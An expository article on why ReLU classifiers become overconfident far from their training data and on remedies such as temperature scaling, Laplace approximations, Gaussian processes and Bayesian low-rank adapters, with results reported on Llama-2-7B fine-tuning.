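# Do remedies for overconfidence far from the training data work in large pretrained transformers?

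## Why ReLU classifiers grow certain far from their data, and what the first remedies do

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes a probability for each class on a fixed list. People who rely on a classifier often need the probability as much as the answer. A doctor, for example, can recheck a diagnosis that comes with 60% and accept one that comes with 99.9%. This works only if the probability drops for inputs unlike the training examples. One very common family of networks is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In these networks, the probability of the predicted class instead rises to nearly 100% as an input moves far enough from the training data. Between 2018 and 2023 researchers, many of them at the University of Tübingen, proved this and designed corrections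 with proofs of their own.

The proofs concern small image classifiers. Today's large language and vision models use a different architecture, the transformer, and get most of their abilities from training on a huge general corpus before anyone adapts them to a task. Researchers disagree about how much of the earlier work applies to these models.

### Confidence and how to measure it

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

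$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the leading class's logit minus the other's. A lead of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 20 leaves about two billionths for the other class. The classifier's confidence is the largest of the $K$ probabilities.

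Confidence is useful as a probability when it agrees with the rate of success, a property that statisticians call calibration: of the answers given with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted $n$ predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

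$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE), computed with 15 bins, was 16.5% for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It was 5.5% for a 152-layer network on the larger ImageNet collection.

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers with the overall class frequencies has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE does not make a classifier good. Such a classifier does score poorly on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. NLL penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. An example whose correct class gets a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one whose correct class gets a billionth has a loss of 20.7. NLL is also the usual training loss, which helps to explain the overconfidence. Once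 a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising confidence. In one CIFAR-100 run, Guo and colleagues saw the error on test images fall from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same images got worse.

Unfamiliar inputs usually have no correct class to compare a prediction with, so the standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), evaluates only ranking. It is the chance that a score marks a random unfamiliar input as more uncertain than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can rank inputs well even if it is poorly calibrated as a probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST set had an average confidence of 91% on random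 Gaussian noise, far too high for images that contain no digit. Its confidence on real digits was higher still, and the AUROC for telling noise from digits by confidence alone was 0.90.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A value above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the probabilities less extreme. Guo and colleagues chose $T$ to minimise NLL on held-out labelled examples, which takes a fraction of a second. The ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet. More flexible corrections mostly did worse on images. One that multiplied the logits by a full matrix overfitted badly and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

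Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits with this property. They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the best temperature is zero, which makes the classifier completely certain of every prediction. A classifier can make no mistakes by luck if the held-out set is small.

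Because it costs so little, temperature scaling is the baseline that any more elaborate method has to beat. It is useful in comparisons between models too: *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) being its full citation, 

used it to strip out differences in overall confidence, which can hide trends in calibration from one model to the next.

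All of this assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, or an image into small square patches. Each token or patch becomes a vector, typically of several hundred to several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately.

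Before a layer reads the residual stream, most current designs apply layer normalization. For a vector $h$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across its entries, it computes

$$\text{LN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - m}{s} + b$$

where $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and many language models skip the subtraction of the mean.) A vector ten times as long gives practically the same result. After the last layer the model normalizes once more and multiplies by a matrix to get the logits, one per token of the vocabulary in a language model and one per class in a classifier.

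Pretraining fits all the weights to a very large general dataset. A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller dataset for a particular task, perhaps a few thousand labelled questions. It often changes only low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights.

### Confidence along a ray

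The central theorem comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). It concerns ray scaling, which multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ so that it moves away from the data along a straight line.

Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network is an affine function, $f(x) = Vx + a$, with one row of $V$ for each class. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and each region has its own $V$ and $a$. This also holds for networks with convolutions, shortcut connections and the usual forms of pooling.

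These regions are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. So a ray that leaves a region can never come back, since the segment between the two visits would have to lie inside the region all along. With finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must at some point enter one and stay for good. From there on the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of that region's $V$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $l$ is

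$$\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x + (a_{k^*} - a_l)$$

and this grows without limit, because the bracket in front is positive and $\alpha$ keeps rising. The confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of $e^{-\text{lead}}$ over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

A tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$ would break the argument. The theorem therefore requires that no region's $V$ have two identical rows. Ties then happen only for a set of directions of measure zero, and the result holds for almost every $x$. Hein and colleagues find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate the condition, unless its output is constant. (If every unit in some layer is off throughout an outer region, the output there *is* constant, and confidence along a ray in that region stays put. The theorem has nothing to offer about such a region.)

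They also tested this by finding the smallest factor by which they had to multiply a uniform random noise image for an ordinary network to reach 99.9% confidence. The median factors were moderate, at 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers (the SVHN set).

But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a photograph multiplied by 28 is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to inputs bounded in this way, and experiments within the bounds gave mixed results. When they brought the scaled noise back within the bounds, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Smoothed noise that had never left the bounds received 82.5% confidence on average from the CIFAR-10 network but only 46% from the digit network, which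 separated it from digits with an AUROC of 0.998. Small, optimised changes to the noise could raise every network's confidence to 100%.

Their remedy was to train on such noise. Training searches near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and pushes the prediction there towards equal probabilities. On CIFAR-10 this cut confidence on optimised noise from 100% to 11%, with no loss of accuracy. The theorem still applies, because the trained model is still a ReLU network. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

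Temperature scaling does not stop confidence from growing with distance either. Dividing the logits by a fixed $T$ turns the lead into $\text{lead}/T$, which still grows without limit. At $T = 10$, an input has to be roughly ten times as far away to reach the same certainty. Keeping confidence down along the whole ray would take a temperature that rises with distance, and held-out examples from near the training data give no reason to choose one.

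### Averaging over the weights

Ordinary training returns a single set of weights, often called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate. A Bayesian treatment keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the training data, and averages predictions over this distribution. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) examines how this averaging affects confidence along a ray. Its main tool is the Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the loss, including the prior term, at those weights, so a weight that the data barely constrain gets a wide spread.

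Take a classifier with two classes, and let $\phi$ be the vector of features that the ReLU layers compute from the input. Give only the last layer's weights a Gaussian posterior, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit is then Gaussian too, with mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. The average of the logistic function over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but a standard approximation gives $\sigma(z)$ with the softened logit

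$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma \phi}}$$

The denominator is positive, so $z$ has the same sign as the original logit and the predicted class does not change.

Far along a ray the features grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The numerator grows at the same rate. The variance grows with $\alpha^2$, and its square root again with $\alpha$. The two growths cancel and $z$ settles at a constant, so the confidence stops short of 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit is at most

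$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, the variance in the direction that the posterior pins down best. A companion theorem gives a similar bound when all layers have a Gaussian posterior. Both cover two classes only, and the bound can be very loose: if the data determine even one direction precisely, $\lambda_{\min}$ is tiny and the guaranteed ceiling sits just under 1.

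In a one-dimensional example, the feature is the input $x$ itself, the trained weight is 2, and the weight's variance is 1, so the logit is $2x$. At $x = 10$ the logit is 20, and the point estimate gives a confidence that rounds to 1 at eight decimals. The softened logit is $20/\sqrt{1 + 39.27} = 3.15$, which gives a confidence of 0.959. As $x$ grows, the softened logit approaches $2/\sqrt{\pi/8} = 3.19$ and the confidence approaches 0.9605.

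| $x$ | Point estimate | Point estimate, $T = 10$ | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8808 | 0.5498 | 0.8448 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.8808 | 0.9590 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9605 |
| 1000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9605 |

The average probability tends to about 0.96 rather than one half because, far from the data, each weight drawn from the posterior gives a probability near 0 or 1, and the draws differ only in which class they favour. A weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is positive in 97.7% of draws, so the exact average tends to 0.977 (the formula's 0.9605 is a slightly low approximation). The limit depends on how much of the posterior lies on one side of zero, so moving farther from the data doesn't bring it down to one half. With a variance of 4 the formula's limit falls to 0.831, but with a variance of a quarter it rises to 0.998, which removes very little of the overconfidence.

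The experiments fit this account, including its limitations. On two-class problems with noise images multiplied by 100, confidence was 98.8% to 100% for the point estimates, 95.9% to 100% with temperature scaling, and 50.6% to 67.5% with a last-layer Laplace approximation. The last-layer approximation also lowered confidence on the real images, from 99.9% to 79.4% for digits. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2000, it lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence to 17.4% but left the digit classifier's at 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced the digit classifier's confidence to 55.6%.

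Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior partly to produce low confidence on uniform noise, so their noise tests resemble what they tuned for. Most of the large improvement was on artificial inputs, and the gains on real unfamiliar images were small. In distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 0.958 for the point estimate, 0.961 with temperature scaling and 0.964 with the last-layer Laplace approximation.

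### Remedies that reach even odds

Confidence falls to equal probabilities only if the logit's variance grows faster than the square of its mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The softened logit then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the paper proves that confidence tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes. In the example above, an extra variance of $x^3/3$ gives a confidence of 0.822 at $x = 10$, 0.633 at 100 and 0.544 at 1000. The predicted class again stays the same.

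Other groups got there without a posterior. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fitted two densities alongside the classifier, one to the training images and one to a broad collection of 80 million small pictures that stood in for everything else. Their prediction is a mixture,

$$p(y \mid x) = (1 - w)\,p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x) + \frac{w}{K}$$

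where $w$ is the probability, according to the two densities, that $x$ belongs to everything else. Both densities are sums of Gaussian bumps. If the bumps for everything else are the wider ones, that density dominates far away, $w$ tends to 1 and the prediction becomes uniform. The theorem even states a distance at which this has happened to within a chosen tolerance. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) likewise joins a classifier to a second network, which discriminates between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the joint confidence falls with distance.

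Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added a "none of these" class to the network. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the features, so far from the training data it overtakes the ordinary logits, which grow only linearly. Training this class requires a set of unfamiliar examples. They also remark that networks with layer normalization do not grow arbitrarily confident far from the data, because their logits stay bounded.

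A Gaussian process reaches even odds by a different mechanism. It is a probability distribution over functions, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ fixes how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. A radial kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs and fades as it grows, as in $e^{-\gamma\|x - x'\|^2}$. Given noisy observations $y$ at the training inputs, the prediction at a new point $x_*$ has

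$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values among the training inputs, $s^2$ is the noise variance and $k_*$ holds the kernel values between $x_*$ and each training input. As $x_*$ moves away from the training data, every entry of $k_*$ goes to zero, so the mean returns to the prior mean of zero and the variance to its prior value. Classification requires approximations to these formulas, but they also depend on $k_*$, and a logit with mean zero gives even odds. In the ReLU classifier, the mean keeps growing, so the variance has to grow fast enough to keep confidence down.

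Hein and colleagues proved the matching result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of such kernels centred on the training examples. If $A$ bounds the summed differences between the weights of any two classes, the probabilities lie within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training example exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

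With ten classes, $A = 100$, $\gamma = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough.

In practice, people place the Gaussian process on a network's features, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity in content. Kristiadi and colleagues found that Gaussian processes on convolutional features were 43% to 59% confident on noise far from the training data, compared with 98.7% to 100% for the point estimates. This is a large drop, but the predictions were still far from uniform. If the network maps an unfamiliar input near the training features, the Gaussian process cannot detect that the input is unfamiliar, so it does not return to its prior. The proposals for transformers put a layer of this kind on a pretrained encoder, so they also depend on the encoder's features to separate unfamiliar inputs from the training data.

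### Far from which data?

These theorems all assume a single training set, so "far from the data" has one meaning. A fine-tuned transformer has both a pretraining set and a fine-tuning set, and an input can be far from one and close to the other.

If someone fine-tunes a language model on a few thousand school science questions and then asks it about contract law, the question is far from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data, which contain a great deal of law. The model may well answer correctly, in which case high confidence would be appropriate. A question about records that exist only in a private archive is far from both datasets, and high confidence would be unwarranted. Fine-tuning the model on that archive would bring the question close to the fine-tuning data, but it would still be far from the pretraining data.

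A method's source of uncertainty determines whether it can respond to distance from the fine-tuning data or from the pretraining data. A posterior over adapter weights, computed from the fine-tuning examples, reflects how well those examples determine the adapter. A Gaussian-process layer fitted during fine-tuning measures distance from the same examples, but in a space that pretraining has largely shaped. Neither has direct access to the pretraining data, which for many models are not public. In experiments, test inputs described as "out-of-distribution" usually lie outside the fine-tuning set, but not necessarily outside the pretraining set.

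There are three views on how to treat such models. The first is that approximate Bayesian inference will still work, and that a posterior over the few weights that fine-tuning changes will reduce confidence much as a last-layer posterior did for small image classifiers. The second is that an output layer whose uncertainty grows as a representation moves away from the training examples will work on a pretrained transformer, and may work better than on a small classifier because the representations are better. The third is that pretraining already solves most of the problem, since it leaves language models somewhat well calibrated, as Mattei and Loureiro put it, and a single temperature can correct most of the miscalibration that later training introduces.

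## The case for a Laplace approximation over low-rank adapters

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) introduced the first Bayesian method designed for low-rank adapters in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. They concede that the advantages of a posterior over the pretrained weights are unclear, because pretraining uses so much data, and that large pretrained models already seem reasonably well calibrated without one. But fine-tuning often uses only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which leave many settings of the new weights about equally plausible, and ordinary training returns just one of them. Fine-tuned models also tend to be overconfident, which a posterior could correct, and fine-tuning takes little enough compute to leave room for the extra computation.

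*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also starts from the premise that models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining but often become overconfident after fine-tuning on a narrow domain.

A wide posterior lowers confidence only where plausible weights give different predictions. Scarce data make such differences likely, but only experiments can show how much they lower the model's confidence.

### What an adapter changes

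Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For an input vector $a$, the layer computes

$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank of the adapter. If $W_0$ is 4096 by 4096 and $r = 8$, then $A$ and $B$ hold 32,768 numbers each. Fine-tuning therefore trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 256. The price is that the change to the layer can respond to only eight directions of its input.

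Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. LoRA was originally meant to save memory. A standard optimizer stores two running averages for every parameter it trains, which triples the memory those parameters take up, and with LoRA only the adapters need this extra memory.

Yang and colleagues saw that the same saving makes a posterior practical to compute. They put rank-8 adapters on two of the matrices in every attention layer of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and one more on the output layer. They report roughly 6 million trainable weights in total, which looks slightly high, since two adapters in each of 32 layers come to 4.2 million and the output layer adds about 0.3 million. The only earlier Laplace approximation for a language model that they knew of covered the last layer of DistilBERT, which has 66 million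 weights.

Even for 6 million weights, the covariance matrix would have 36 trillion entries and fill about 144 terabytes, so most of the method consists of ways to avoid constructing it.

### From trained weights to a posterior

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, is applied after ordinary fine-tuning and does not change the trained weights. Let $\theta$ be the list of all adapter weights and $\hat\theta$ their trained values. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision. An adapter of zeros leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so a large $\lambda$ means believing that the pretrained model needs little adjustment.

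The log posterior is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the training labels minus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. The Laplace approximation fits a quadratic to this function at its peak, $\hat\theta$, which gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and the inverse curvature as its covariance.

The true curvature of a neural network can be negative in some directions, where a variance would make no sense. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Fisher information,

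$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n)^\top\right], \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The expectation is over labels $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. (Their printed formula omits the logarithms, which *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes.) $F$ is a sum of squares, so it is never negative in any direction, and adding $\lambda I$ makes the inverse well defined.

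With two classes, each training example contributes $p(1-p)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ to the Fisher matrix, where $f$ is the difference between the two logits and $p$ is the probability of one of the classes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an example predicted at 0.5 and about 0.001, or 250 times smaller, for one predicted at 0.999. So a model whose predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 on nearly all its training examples has a small Fisher matrix and, for a given $\lambda$, a wide posterior. A wide posterior is useful here because such a model is also likely to be overconfident, but the formula doesn't ensure that the width is right.

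### Kronecker factors, and why one of them has to shrink

Laplace-LoRA then shrinks $F$ by ignoring interactions between layers and treating $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers, each with its own block of the matrix. For a linear layer with input $a$, let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weight matrix is then $ga^\top$, and the layer's block of the Fisher matrix is a sum of terms of the form $(aa^\top) \otimes (gg^\top)$. Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix.

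Kronecker-factored curvature (KFAC) averages the two parts separately and multiplies afterwards:

$$F_\ell \approx N\;\overline{aa^\top} \otimes \overline{gg^\top}$$

This factorization would be exact if inputs and gradients were independent. For the 8 by 4096 matrix $A$, the full block has over a billion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million and 64.

But 16.8 million is the size of the frozen matrix $W_0$, so storing the large factor would cancel LoRA's memory savings. Yang and colleagues store it as a product $CC^\top$, where $C$ is a 4096 by 10 matrix with 40,960 entries. They build $C$ up as the training data pass through the model, without ever holding the full 4096 by 4096 matrix in memory. They add each new vector to the ten existing columns, use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the enlarged matrix is largest, and keep the top ten as the new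 $C$.

Dropping the remaining directions makes the posterior wider, because the weights keep their full prior variance in those directions, as if the training data contained no information about them.

### Setting the prior precision

The width of the posterior now depends heavily on $\lambda$. The usual way to choose such a number is to try several values on held-out data, but with a few hundred examples there is little to hold out. Laplace-LoRA uses the marginal likelihood instead, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Under the Gaussian approximation its logarithm is

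$$\log p(y \mid X, \hat\theta) + \frac{D}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(F + \lambda I)$$

with $D$ the number of adapter weights. Yang and colleagues increase this by 100 gradient steps on $\lambda$. At the maximum,

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\|\hat\theta\|^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{i} \frac{f_i}{f_i + \lambda}$$

where the $f_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. The quantity $\gamma$ roughly counts the directions that the data determine better than the prior does.

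The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is the peak of the posterior, which includes the prior, but the published runs used a weight decay of zero, so no prior acted during training and $\hat\theta$ maximises the likelihood alone. Nothing pulled the random starting values of $A$ towards zero, and they inflate $\|\hat\theta\|^2$. If the model is also nearly certain of its training examples, the $f_i$ are small and so is $\gamma$. The larger $\|\hat\theta\|^2$ and the smaller $\gamma$ both lower $\lambda$, which widens the posterior.

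How much the choice matters became clearer in October 2026, when Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, derived a value for $\lambda$ that needs neither a trained adapter nor validation data. They start from the pretrained model's errors $r_n = y_n - p_n$ on the fine-tuning labels. If one adapter drawn from the prior had produced all these labels, the errors on two different examples would be correlated:

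$$\mathbb{E}[r_n r_m] \approx v\,\langle g_n, g_m\rangle$$

Here $g_n$ is the gradient of the model's predicted probability on example $n$, and $v$ is the prior variance of one entry of the adapter's product $BA$. Fitting $v$ by least squares over all pairs of examples gives $\lambda$. The calculation took at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning took 30 to 40 minutes.

They tested it on RoBERTa-large, a text encoder from 2019, with four classification tasks and 64 to 4,096 training examples. Every method used the same fine-tuned weights and the same curvature and differed only in $\lambda$. The new value gave a lower NLL than the point estimate in all 46 runs, and a lower one than marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. With 64 examples, it was the only choice made without validation data that improved on the pretrained model. This counts against the original recipe, because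 the argument from scarcity should be strongest for very small datasets. Searching for $\lambda$ on validation data lowered the NLL by a further 0.03 to 0.09.

### Predicting with a linearised network

One could now draw adapter weights from the posterior, run the network with each draw and average the results. Yang and colleagues instead follow earlier work which found that a linearised network usually predicts better. They approximate the logits for a new input $x_*$ by

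$$f_\theta(x_*) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x_*) + J(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

where $J$ holds the gradient of each logit with respect to every adapter weight. The Fisher matrix is the curvature of this linearised model at $\hat\theta$, so the posterior fits it better than it fits the real network, in which a random draw of weights may land somewhere that behaves quite differently.

A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian. The logits therefore have the trained model's logits as their mean and the covariance $\Lambda = J\Sigma J^\top$. With the low-rank factors, the Fisher matrix of each adapter matrix has the form $UU^\top$, and its contribution to the covariance becomes

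$$\frac{1}{\lambda}JJ^\top - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\,JU\left(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}U^\top U\right)^{-1}U^\top J^\top$$

The first term is the variance under the prior alone, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. At rank 8 with ten retained directions, the matrix to invert is only 80 by 80. If the gradients for a new question are orthogonal to those for the training questions, the second term is zero and the variance of the logits stays at its prior value. Distance from the fine-tuning data could affect the prediction in this way, and Yang and colleagues report lower calibration error on questions from other subjects.

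The last step draws logits from this Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities. A multi-class version of the closed formula that Kristiadi and colleagues used for two classes performed considerably worse here, probably because it leaves out the covariance between logits. Suppose two logits differ by 6, each has variance 16 and their correlation is 0.9. Most of the noise moves both logits together, which doesn't affect the softmax, so their difference has a variance of only 3.2 and the averaged confidence is about 99%. Without the correlation, the variance of the difference would be 32 and the confidence about 84%.

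*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) objects that a Laplace approximation relies on a local quadratic fit to the log posterior, which can be poor where the curvature is high. Linearising the classifier helps somewhat, because its log posterior then has a single peak. But the log posterior still isn't quadratic, and it is furthest from quadratic when the predictions are close to 0 or 1, as they are in an overfitted model.

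### The 2023 results on Llama-2-7B

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of questions. Winogrande, used in a small and a medium version, consists of sentences with a gap and two options for filling it. The two ARC sets and OpenBookQA consist of school science questions with four options, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The model answers with a single token, so the task is classification over the logits of the permitted answers. The main comparison uses the weights after 5,000 training steps of four examples each, with no validation set.

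Each run used 20,000 examples, so the model went through the small datasets many times. The third column below is calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Question set | Training examples | Passes over the data | ECE, point estimate | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | NLL, point estimate | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 31 | 31.2% | 2.1% | 3.15 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 31.0% | 7.4% | 3.28 | 0.88 |
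| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 9 | 13.4% | 5.4% | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2,558 | 8 | 23.0% | 7.4% | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 4 | 16.1% | 6.4% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 2 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Accuracy changed by a percentage point at most. On Winogrande-small it was 67.4% before and 67.3% after.

An NLL of 3.15 on two-option questions is much worse than the 0.69 a model would score by giving each option a probability of 50%. The point estimate was wrong on about a third of these questions, and its NLL implies that in those cases it typically gave the correct option a probability of less than one in ten thousand. Laplace-LoRA removed these extreme mistakes.

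It is less clear how well Laplace-LoRA distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. A classifier that assigned 67.3% confidence to every answer on Winogrande-small would have an NLL of 0.63, only slightly worse than Laplace-LoRA's 0.60. On Winogrande-medium, the same calculation gives 0.58, which is better than Laplace-LoRA's 0.63. On the other four datasets, Laplace-LoRA's NLL is lower than this crude baseline's by 0.06 to 0.15, so its probabilities carry some information about individual questions there. But much of its improvement over the point estimate comes from lowering confidence on easy and hard questions alike.

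The rival methods improved calibration less. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter at prediction time and averages ten passes, lowered the ECE on Winogrande-small to 29.4%, and averaging three separately trained adapters lowered it to 24.7%. The exception was BoolQ, where averaging over the last three saved checkpoints gave an ECE of 1.2% and an NLL of 0.33, both slightly better than Laplace-LoRA's.

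### Which weights carry the uncertainty

For small image classifiers, a posterior over the last layer was enough to lower confidence far from the training data. With low-rank adapters, the equivalent is a posterior over the output layer's adapter alone, which helped much less than a posterior over all the adapters. It reduced the ECE on Winogrande-small from 31.2% to 22.8% but barely changed it on Winogrande-medium, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. Yang and colleagues broke down the spread of the logits by source and found that nearly all of it came from the adapters below the output layer.

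A last-layer posterior can still produce a wide spread if $\lambda$ is low enough, and tuning $\lambda$ on validation data achieved this with reasonable results. Yang and colleagues note that such a posterior differs greatly from what Bayesian reasoning would give, because it attributes the lower layers' uncertainty to the last layer. The approximation didn't need to cover every layer, though. With 24 of the 32 layers, the ECE was 2.0% on Winogrande-small and 3.7% on OpenBookQA, against 2.1% and 6.4% with all of them.

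A diagonal approximation, which keeps one number per weight and ignores all correlations between weights, is much simpler than Kronecker factors, but it made calibration worse. On BoolQ it raised the ECE from 4.0% to 17.0%, and on ARC-Easy from 13.4% to 16.6%, with a loss of about two points of accuracy. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), which uses a diagonal version for another purpose, acknowledges that this approximation discards the interactions among weights within and across layers.

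For example, suppose that 100 weights affect the training examples only through their sum, that every entry of their Fisher matrix is 100, and that $\lambda = 1$. The true posterior variance of the sum is about 0.01. The diagonal version treats the weights as independent and gives the sum a variance of 0.99, so the predicted variance on familiar inputs is about a hundred times too large. The data contain no information about the difference between two of the weights, which has a true variance of 2. The diagonal version gives this difference a variance of about 0.02, so it understates the variance about a hundredfold on an unfamiliar input that depends on the difference.

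The BoolQ result shows the first of these errors. The model is right 86% of the time, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 14%. The ECE is 17%, so at least part of the gap must be underconfidence on familiar questions.

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the same six datasets. Average ECE fell from 18.7% to 8.2% with Kronecker factors but rose to 19.9% with the diagonal, which also lowered accuracy by three points.

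### Is the baseline too easy to beat?

One could read the experiment as a repair of bad training. Thirty-one passes over 640 questions would overfit almost any model, and few practitioners would use the resulting model. The largest gains in the table are on the datasets with the most passes, and there is little to gain on BoolQ, which had only two.

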